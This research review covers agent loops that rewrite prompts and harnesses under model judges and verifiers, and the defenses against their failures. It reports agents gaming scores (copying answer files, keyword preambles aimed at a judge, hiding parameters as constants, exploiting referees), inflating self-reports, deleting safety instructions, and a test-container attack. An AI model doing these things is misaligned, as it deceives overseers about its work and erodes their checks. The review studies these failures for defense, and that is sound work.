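Labelled answers can expose a bad reward only where there is a right answer. A contract can be edited well in many ways, and no program can list them all. People can grade such edits, but not as fast as a loop produces them, so a model judge is often the only practical score. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 publicly shared loops by hand and found that 22% relied mainly on a model judge, while 70% relied on exact tests or fixed rules.

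A judge that is good enough to grade finished work may still be a poor target for a loop to optimize. Suppose the judge overrates a phrase that appears in 1 of 50 rewrites of a prompt. Someone who grades a single rewrite will rarely see the phrase, but a loop that tries 100 rewrites will probably produce it, and the gate will then keep the rewrite that contains it.

### How Wahi's loops went wrong

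*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code-quality rating. Failures in these loops led to a system called PROCTOR. The paper is a field report by one author, based on ten sets of 9 to 100 cases, with single runs and one unnamed family of models. It is good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

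In one early experiment, the loop was tuning the prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text without ratings. The evaluation code could not read this text and silently filled in a 3 for each rating. The reference ratings were closer to a constant 3 than to the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the gate promoted the prompt with no rubric.

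Other agents had file tools and worked in folders that still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, which they copied. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% when Wahi removed the tools and the old files. Losing the tools may explain some of that gap. In one test without the tools and old files, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a file.

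A wrong label did more lasting damage. A bug in the code that converted human feedback into labels marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

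These failures came from a parser, leftover files and a label, so they could have misled a loop with no model judge. In Wahi's clearest case of gaming the judge itself, a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The loop added a fixed preamble full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

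### Separate roles and a rule the judge can't override

PROCTOR divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it.

| Component | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Runs evaluations, applies changes, keeps records | May apply only changes that pass the mechanical checks and the Teacher |
| Critic | Diagnoses failed cases | May not write prompt text |
| Optimizer | Drafts a small change to the prompt | Can't run tests or apply the change |
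| Teacher | Judges the draft against a rubric | Can't edit the draft or overrule a mechanical rejection |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher are model calls without tools or file access, and they see only training cases. For a proposed change *p* to a prompt *S*, the Orchestrator applies the change only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where *M* is the result of the mechanical checks and *T* is the Teacher's verdict. It then runs the evaluation again and keeps the change only if

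R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

where *R* is the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is unchanged. A change that fails any of them is out, even if the Teacher likes it.

In about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.
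- Three told the agent to use tools.
- Two added too many examples.
- One replaced the rubric with a placeholder.
- One involved an agent that passed an impossible case.

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate. The total slightly overstates how well the mechanical checks performed. Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder, and the two rejections for extra examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one.

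The rule also has a larger gap on the contract tasks with free-form answers, where the pass rate *R* comes from a model judge. A preamble that fools this judge raises *R*, and it would also raise the score on held-out cases, because the same judge grades them. Although PROCTOR prevents the Teacher from approving a change alone, the loop can still exploit the judge.

Wahi reports other weaknesses. The Teacher is also a model judge, and it reads text written to persuade it. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections, so it may learn what the Teacher accepts instead of how to write a better prompt. The search for tool instructions misses any wording that isn't on its list. Most held-out sets have only four to eight cases. The best evidence that improvements carry over comes from the 100-case set, where the score rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and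 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones.

### Planted impossible cases

Wahi discovered the copied answers through a mistake in the 47-case set. One case required the agent to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would reach that answer, but the agents that had read the answer files gave it. PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose. If one of 47 cases is impossible, an honest agent can score at most 46, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

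The method works even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers. An alarm triggered by passing the planted case would be more sensitive than one triggered by a perfect total, since an agent might copy the planted answer and still fail other cases. The gate's score should also exclude the planted case, or the loop will reward candidates for passing it. An agent that recognizes the case could fail it deliberately, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

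Designers need to check that the case really is impossible. For the software tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran each altered test against the original correct fix and the unchanged code. They discarded 3.4% of one type of alteration and 8.8% of another because the fix or the unchanged code passed.

If agents can read the tests, a planted faulty test can reveal whether they fit their programs to it, as well as whether they steal answers. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks with an incorrect or contradictory test. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. In every pass, the agent had fitted its program to the faulty test.

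### A controlled test with hidden answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens when a judge's approval becomes the goal. In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without running them. Hidden unit tests determined which programs were correct. Of programs picked at random, the judge accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the tests. Of the judge's favorites for each problem, it accepted about 88%, but only 29% passed.

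In a second experiment, Zhou trained a larger Qwen model on school math problems and rewarded answers that the model itself judged correct. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's overestimate did not grow, so rewarding the judge's approval was what made the overestimate grow in the first run.

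The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy is

gap = (1 − a)f − am

where *a* is the true accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* is the share of right answers it rejects. If *f* is 90% and *m* is 5%, an agent with 20% accuracy has a gap of 71 points, but one with 90% accuracy has a gap of under 5. A judge is therefore most misleading on tasks the agent usually fails, which are also the tasks with the most room for improvement. Zhou kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 84% before training and the gap after it was only 9 points.

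When Zhou told the judge to recompute each answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the two answers can be matched exactly. It made the smallest judge slightly worse on the programming problems, and it wouldn't work for contract edits, where two good answers may look nothing alike.

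Zhou's experiments changed a model's weights or chose among its answers. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studied a loop that rewrites prompts, which is closer to rewriting a harness. It used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a model had to solve a word puzzle and list possible objections to its own solution, and a model grader read both. The model could score higher by leaving out the objections, since they might alert the grader to mistakes.

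Across the tasks, optimization generally raised the flawed reward and lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted. But the exploit was usually written in the prompt in plain language, and deleting those instructions reduced the gaming and raised the separate measure. Removing exploits may be harder in practice, because the researchers had encouraged the rewriting model to look for them and had told the model cleaning the prompts which one to remove.

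### Loops that mistake activity for progress

A loop's scores of its own work can also mislead without any clever exploit. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that ran a consumer web service for six weeks and judged its own work by whether it had produced a new analysis. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while recorded visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

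In a controlled experiment, Park and Choi had an agent edit a signup page for six cycles per run. A simulation that the agent could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up. They compared three ways of deciding which edits to keep, with three runs of each. The starting page averaged 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Useless or harmful edits accepted | Real improvements accepted | Average signups at the end |
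|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 86.7 |
| The simulated signups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent described its edit as an improvement in all 54 cycles. The judge read the full page, the edit and its own earlier verdicts, and was instructed to reject any edit without good evidence. Even so, 44% of the edits it accepted brought no improvement, compared with 56% of all the edits the agent called improvements. The result in the last row is perfect by definition, because the loop keeps edits based on the same number used to measure improvement.

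The judge could not tell from the page how visitors would respond. It accepted an edit that lowered signups by adding star ratings and user counts, and it rejected several edits that raised signups. On a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements that anyone could check on the page, the same judge accepted no useless edits.

Park and Choi therefore propose an evaluator that checks what has actually changed instead of relying on the agent's account. It runs as a separate process and checks databases, version history and web analytics. If nothing has changed and there is no valid evidence of useful work, it writes a rejection that the next cycle must read first. The evaluator still worked when it returned only its verdict and withheld the signup numbers. The final average was then 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

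The size of the effect depends heavily on the simulation, which calculated signups from four page features using weights the researchers chose. The researchers are right that real website experiments also often contradict expert opinion, but three runs on one invented site can't show how often a judge would fail on a real one. A measured outcome can also leave out something the site owner cares about. When the agent removed the email verification step, signups rose and the simulation counted an improvement. The judge had rejected the edit because it would only add unverified accounts, and many site owners would reject it for the same reason.

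### Faults that fixed rules miss

Model judges can recognize faults that are hard to express as rules. In Ghosh's experiments, a model judge caught all 55 cheating programs, while fixed rules caught 27. One rule searched for test values copied into the program, so it missed special cases written in other ways. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, and these contained something unusual, such as an attempt to install software without permission. Gabor and colleagues found that judges had a similar strength in EvilGenie.

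These agents weren't trying to get past a judge, and their tricks were plain. The judge also caught all 140 cheats that Ghosh scripted, some heavily disguised, but it read a record that the agent couldn't alter. In a separate demonstration, rewriting the transcript on the agent's side hid two commands from a simple keyword filter standing in for a judge, but a signed log outside the sandbox still contained them.

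Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on ImpossibleBench's contest problems but 42% to 65% on its software projects. Judges can also detect a fault but misinterpret it. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive.

### What calibration fixes

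Designers can compare a judge with human ratings and adjust its instructions until the two agree more often. Wahi tried this for six rounds on 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks on servers | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
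| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped. A judge that gives its score first may then invent reasons for it, and asking for the reasons first prevents this. But 51.9% agreement is 28 of the 54 directories, compared with 25 for the original rubric, and Wahi ran each version once. A model also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the directories, after calibration against engineers' ratings of the other 15. Agreement had reached 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning, so that small set greatly overstated the judge's accuracy.

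A judge's high overall agreement with people may not help a loop choose between candidates. Some questions get good answers from almost every model and others get bad ones, so a judge can agree with people just by recognizing the easy questions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

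Many answers had tied for the top score. On 7,000 pairs of answers, having the judge pick the better one instead of scoring each separately raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%, though 500 easy pairs in the set inflated both figures. A loop that compares a new agent with the current one could use the same kind of direct comparison on each task, and designers should calibrate the judge on those comparisons.

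### What extra judges fix

A panel can cancel out mistakes that its members make independently, but model judges often make the same ones. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

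Better ways of counting votes don't solve the problem of judges sharing errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth slightly more than two independent judges. The panel's best member matched or beat its majority vote on three language-reasoning datasets. Weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with the correct answers available. Adding weaker models makes errors more varied but also more frequent. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

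Macedo advises using a different model as judge, so that an agent never approves its own work. This removes a model's bias toward its own output, but models from different families can still accept the same wrong answers. After Zhou's Qwen model had trained with its own verdicts as the reward, a Gemma judge accepted 92% of its wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. A panel that required all three models to accept an answer still accepted at least 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

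Model judges from different companies can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Prasad and colleagues used Claude and GPT judges that agreed on 93.6% of BaitBench runs. In a human check of deliberately difficult cases, the judges agreed on 23, but the human label matched theirs on only 18 of those.

Gains under one judge sometimes hold under others. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that prompts optimized for a lenient judge carried over to a strict one better than the reverse. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), prompts from a new optimization method kept their lead over prompts from an older one when judges from other model families scored the same outputs. Those judges could compare the outputs with reference answers, which a loop for open-ended work usually lacks.

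## What happens when the defenses are combined in one system?

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two defenses at a time. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that combines a fixed kernel, an editable harness, private scores, separate scoring sandboxes and an acceptance gate. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model use. Its agents improved on four published results in quantum information. They also gamed their scores four times, and the gate rejected the only harness change that reached it.

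### The kernel and one solution's path through it

The kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden data, the archive, the gate and the spending limits. The system may change only what Ganesan calls its genome, which includes prompts, tools, a playbook of lessons, and the instructions for the agent that proposes harness changes. Agents work in sandboxes that hold neither kernel code nor hidden data, and the network is off by default. The kernel keeps its own record of tool calls and scores every solution in a second, fresh sandbox. An attack cited in Zhang and colleagues' work on Veritas shows why the second sandbox matters. The attack scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a task, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

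In one successful run, the problem was to find a quantum circuit that prepares an error-correcting state. The best published circuits needed 44 two-qubit gates in 8 layers, or 45 in 7. The kernel gave a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent the problem, Ganesan's notes, an earlier circuit, the public scores so far, and a strategy called "aggressive rewrite". The agent rewrote the search program in C, changed the quantity it minimized, and after 25 minutes produced a circuit with 44 gates in 6 layers. The kernel checked the circuit in its own sandbox and stored it. The run cost $2.86, under the usual cap of $4.

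Stored solutions can become starting points for later runs. The kernel picks them at random with weights

weight = σ(10(s − s̄)) / (1 + c)

where *s* is the solution's public score, *s̄* is the average public score of the best three, *c* is the number of runs that have already started from it, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A solution at the average with four descendants has a weight of 0.1. One that scores 0.2 lower but has no descendants has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be next.

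Ganesan took the split between public and private scores from AIDE², which uses the private score to determine which agents survive. The Infinity Machine's search for solutions uses the public score, not the private one, to choose its starting points and the session's final answer. Ganesan then reports that answer's private score. Hidden data can therefore expose a false gain, but it can't stop a gamed solution from being chosen as the final answer.

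Tasks with an exact checker, such as the circuit task, have no hidden data. The kernel computes their "private" score by rerunning the same verifier in its own sandbox. This catches an agent that misreports its result but not one that exploits the verifier.

On other tasks the two scores did differ, though some gains were nearly as large on the hidden test. Agents redesigning a chip component cut its energy use per operation by 77.7%, to 128.8 femtojoules on the public workload and 130.1 on a hidden one. One agent declined to submit a variant that was 1.6% better, because the variant's timing margin was tiny and a failure on the hidden workload would have scored zero.

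### The gate and its one decision

The gate applies to changes to the harness, not to solutions. Its only real case began when the system reviewed its first 16 runs on research problems and wrote four pieces of advice for the playbook: avoid searches that earlier runs had tried, try a restricted search briefly before committing many resources to it, check that a stand-in score tracks the real one, and use the supplied checker. The kernel then compared the harness with and without this advice.

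| Check | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files | At most 12 changed, all in the genome | Passed |
| Three held-in tasks | Score may not fall by more than 0.03 | Rose from 0.927 to 0.944 |
| Two held-out tasks | Score may not fall by more than 0.03 | Stayed at 1.000 |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times the current harness | Rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times |
| Human review | Required for a gain above 0.3 | Not triggered |

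The advice failed only on cost, and would have passed at $4.08 or less. According to Ganesan, it made the agents run more experiments. Those may not be worth the money on the gate's five tasks, which include writing a file parser and merging intervals, but may be worth it on an open research problem. None of the gate's tasks is an open research problem, so the gate can't measure that benefit.

The gate's other numbers offer less protection than they seem to. The gate requires only that a change not make results clearly worse, so a useless but harmless change would pass. It runs each task once, so a difference of 0.017 can't be distinguished from noise. No change could have triggered the review threshold, because scores cannot exceed 1 and the current harness had only 0.073 left to gain on one set of tasks and nothing on the other.

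A gate that watches scores and costs can also let an agent remove its own safeguards. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested this in 411 loops under ten gate rules, using harnesses with four overlapping safety instructions. Deleting one instruction did little measurable harm while another still blocked the same behavior, so gates often accepted the deletion. One resulting harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the model it had evolved on, but in 57.5% with a weaker model. Larger test batches could make this worse. When the safety instructions lowered task success by a fixed amount, a gate based on a significance test kept all six harnesses safe with 20 tasks per batch but none with 40, because the larger batches let it detect the small gain from deleting the instructions. The Infinity Machine's spending caps and network limits are in the kernel, where such edits can't reach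 them, but the safety advice in its prompts can still be deleted.

Since the gate accepted nothing, every discovery came from the original harness. Ganesan made the most important changes. After a first session on one quantum problem found nothing, Ganesan rewrote the list of strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session produced one of the four new results. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the system has improved itself on these problems.

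### Four gamed scores in 104 runs

The kernel recorded 104 runs in the fourteen problem campaigns. In 39, the agent beat the public score of its starting solution. Another 58 matched it, two did worse and five produced nothing valid. Eight of the 39 gained wholly or partly because of a scorer that Ganesan later fixed, which leaves 31 improved runs, or 30% of the total. Three of the eight were outright gaming. The other five came from a planet-search problem whose scoring program turned out to be exploitable.

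One task was to build the smallest transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that can add two 10-digit numbers. The rules come from AdderBoard, a public challenge run by Papailiopoulos. The model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right, and it must do the adding itself, not leave it to the code around it. Its size is the number of distinct parameters it has, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes.

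In the first session, an agent built a model with five parameters that got every test addition right. In the next session, agents reduced the count to one in 2.5 minutes by moving the other four numbers into the program as fixed constants. The model still needed all five numbers, but the counter no longer included four of them. In its final message, the agent warned that a human reviewer could read the constants "as weights hidden in the architecture".

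The exact checker failed here because it counted parameters by where numbers were stored, not by whether the model depended on them. The private test used additions that the agents had not seen, but it could not reveal the problem because the one-parameter model added correctly. Ganesan changed the counter to include constants that act as weights, which brought the count back to five. People already disagreed about what to count as a parameter. Ganesan lists the previous record as 10 parameters under strict counting and 6 under a disputed count.

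**Partial credit.** Another task concerned quantum codes on seven qubits that can detect any single error. The size of a code, *K*, measures how much it can store. Codes with *K* = 24 exist, and nobody knows whether 25 or 26 is possible. The verifier calculated an error *r*, which is zero for a true code. It gave a score of *K* if *r* was below 10⁻⁹, and otherwise

score = (K − 1) + 0.999 × (−log₁₀ r) / 9

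with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1. An agent submitted a candidate with *K* = 25 and *r* = 0.072, which is nowhere near a code. The formula gave it 24.13, more than the 24 for a real code. After conversion to the kernel's scale, it led by 0.8127 to 0.80.

The formula ranked almost any failed attempt at 25 above a confirmed 24. The private score was not an independent check because it came from the same verifier. Ganesan now gives partial credit only when *r* is below 0.01. If the rest of the formula is unchanged, a failed attempt with an error of 0.005 would still outrank the real code. It would be safer to use partial credit only to choose starting points, and to require *r* below 10⁻⁹ for the session's answer.

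The other two incidents involved data from TESS, a space telescope that looks for the dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. Agents submitted lists of possible discoveries, and a scoring program called the referee measured each one again. The first referee accepted candidates that appeared to block 500% to 1,200% of their star's light, which were glitches in the data. The second referee limited credit for common kinds of object but not for dips seen only once or twice. One agent noted this in its notebook and submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs, using the gap between the two dips in each pair as the planet's supposed orbital period.

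This task had real hidden data, in the form of later observations, but it helped less than one might expect. When Ganesan rescored the first gamed list with the second referee, its public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and its private score from 77.5 to 21.75. The flawed referee had inflated the private score more than threefold. After further fixes, the referee accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates in one set and none of 80 random fakes. This suggests that the referee can catch honest mistakes, but random fakes are much easier to reject than claims an agent has fitted to the referee's rules.

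In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those reports takes little effort, but it works only as long as agents keep describing their exploits.

### When an agent writes the verifier

In these campaigns Ganesan chose each problem and wrote its verifier. The system also has an autonomous mode that starts from a short written goal, and in three runs of it an agent did both jobs. Each run went through five stages:

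1. A scout agent picks an open problem, looks up the record, and writes the problem statement, the verifier, a starting solution and a set of known cases.
2. The kernel runs the verifier on those cases. Valid ones must get their stated values, and the verifier must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution.
3. An auditor looks for newer records and writes invalid solutions designed to fool the verifier. The kernel runs every one of them.
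4. Agents search for a better solution.
5. A checker, given only the problem statement and the best solution, writes its own verifier and compares results.

The audit worked best in the first run. The scout chose a problem about sets of 16-digit binary words that can still be told apart after any two digits are lost, and cited a 2026 paper with a record of 215 words. The auditor found a 223-word set on a public leaderboard, then downloaded and confirmed it. The kernel sent the task back to the scout. Without this step, agents could have rediscovered a published set and reported it as a new record. The auditor also wrote 18 trick solutions, including words padded with extra characters and digits from other alphabets, and the verifier rejected them all. The search then ended with a set of 223 words, which tied the published one.

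All three runs ended in ties and cost $27.42 in total. In the third, two literature services blocked the scout and the auditor for sending too many requests, so the kernel approved the task based on a single web page. The final report disclosed this.

### The score that ran backwards

The second run looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparators that each compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. For 31 inputs, the best known network has 180 comparators. The scout wrote an exact verifier that tests all 2.1 billion possible inputs of zeros and ones, which is enough to prove that a network sorts any input. But it reversed the two ends of the range used to convert sizes into scores.

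| Comparators | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (a standard design) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The kernel's test confirmed that the verifier counted comparators correctly, but not that fewer comparators earned a higher score. The auditor read the range as the scout had intended and reported 0.545 for the record. The agent that wrote the final report noticed the conflict with the recorded 0.4545 but didn't work out the cause. The blind checker correctly confirmed that the highest-scoring solution was a valid network, but it could not have found the cause because it received only that solution.

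The mistake did no damage because no agent found a network with 179 comparators. If one had, the kernel would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the report. Agents could also have scored 1.0 by adding six useless comparators to the record network. None did, presumably because they were pursuing the written goal rather than the score.

The scout's known cases included valid networks with 186, 181 and 180 comparators, so ranking those three by score would have revealed the error. Ganesan, who also reversed the score when first setting up the chip task, plans to add such a check. Clearer notation would also help. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) labels each measure as "higher is better", "lower is better" or one of two other types, according to what it means. The Infinity Machine's task was already set to minimize, but the order of the two range limits could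 undo that setting without warning.

Each task also had only 8 to 12 known cases, chosen by the scout that wrote the verifier. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a verifier on 1,200 cases that were not used to calibrate it. The verifier wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected six, which gives a usable estimate of its error rate. Zhang and colleagues test the cases instead, by deleting one check from a verifier and seeing whether any case exposes the gap. Neither method would have caught the reversed score, because both test only whether an answer is valid.

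### Which defense did the work?

Ganesan concludes that private scores and calibrated verifiers, rather than instructions, kept the results trustworthy. The evidence is better for calibration than for private scores. The audit caught a stale record before the search began, and stricter scorers removed the false gains. In the first two incidents described above, however, the private check had the same flaw as the public one, and in the planet search the private score was badly inflated. Ganesan acknowledges that the private tests were only as good as the verifiers behind them.

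The four quantum records don't depend on how much each defense contributed, because each record has an exact or interval-arithmetic certificate. The defenses' individual contributions remain unproven. One person ran the whole project, with one model for the proposals and one to three sessions per problem, and no run left out a defense to see what would change. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the agents' records systematically, so some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

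A fair test would run the same problems with the original flawed scorers in four versions of the system: with private scores, with calibration, with both and with neither. All four would need the same model, budget and starting solutions, and a stricter verifier that none of them used would judge the results. The private scores would have to select the winner, because otherwise they could not prevent gaming. Detecting a fall in the gaming rate from 40% to 20% would take about 80 independent runs per version, or 320 in total, which would cost roughly $530 at the average cost of the recorded runs. In practice the test would need more runs, because runs in the same session build on one another and so are not independent.

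*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a smaller problem. Six models wrote programs to play the video game Breakout, then revised both the programs and their own tests for ten rounds, with three runs per setting. With no outside check, nearly all the final programs passed at least 90% of the tests their models had written, but they averaged 9.1 points across the six models, compared with 1.7 for a random player and 30.5 for a human.

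When a hidden audit compared each new program with the current one and returned only "accept" or "reject", the average score rose to 21.5. When the agents could also see the audit's scores, the average was 15.4, and no model did better than it had with the scores hidden. With a gate that relied on the agents' own tests, the five models that finished in time averaged 9.6, so the ability to undo a bad change doesn't explain the gain. Results varied widely between runs, and one model averaged 35.1 with a spread of 26 points either way. The experiment supports keeping an audit's scores secret, but it can't show what calibration adds because it used only one fixed, sound audit.
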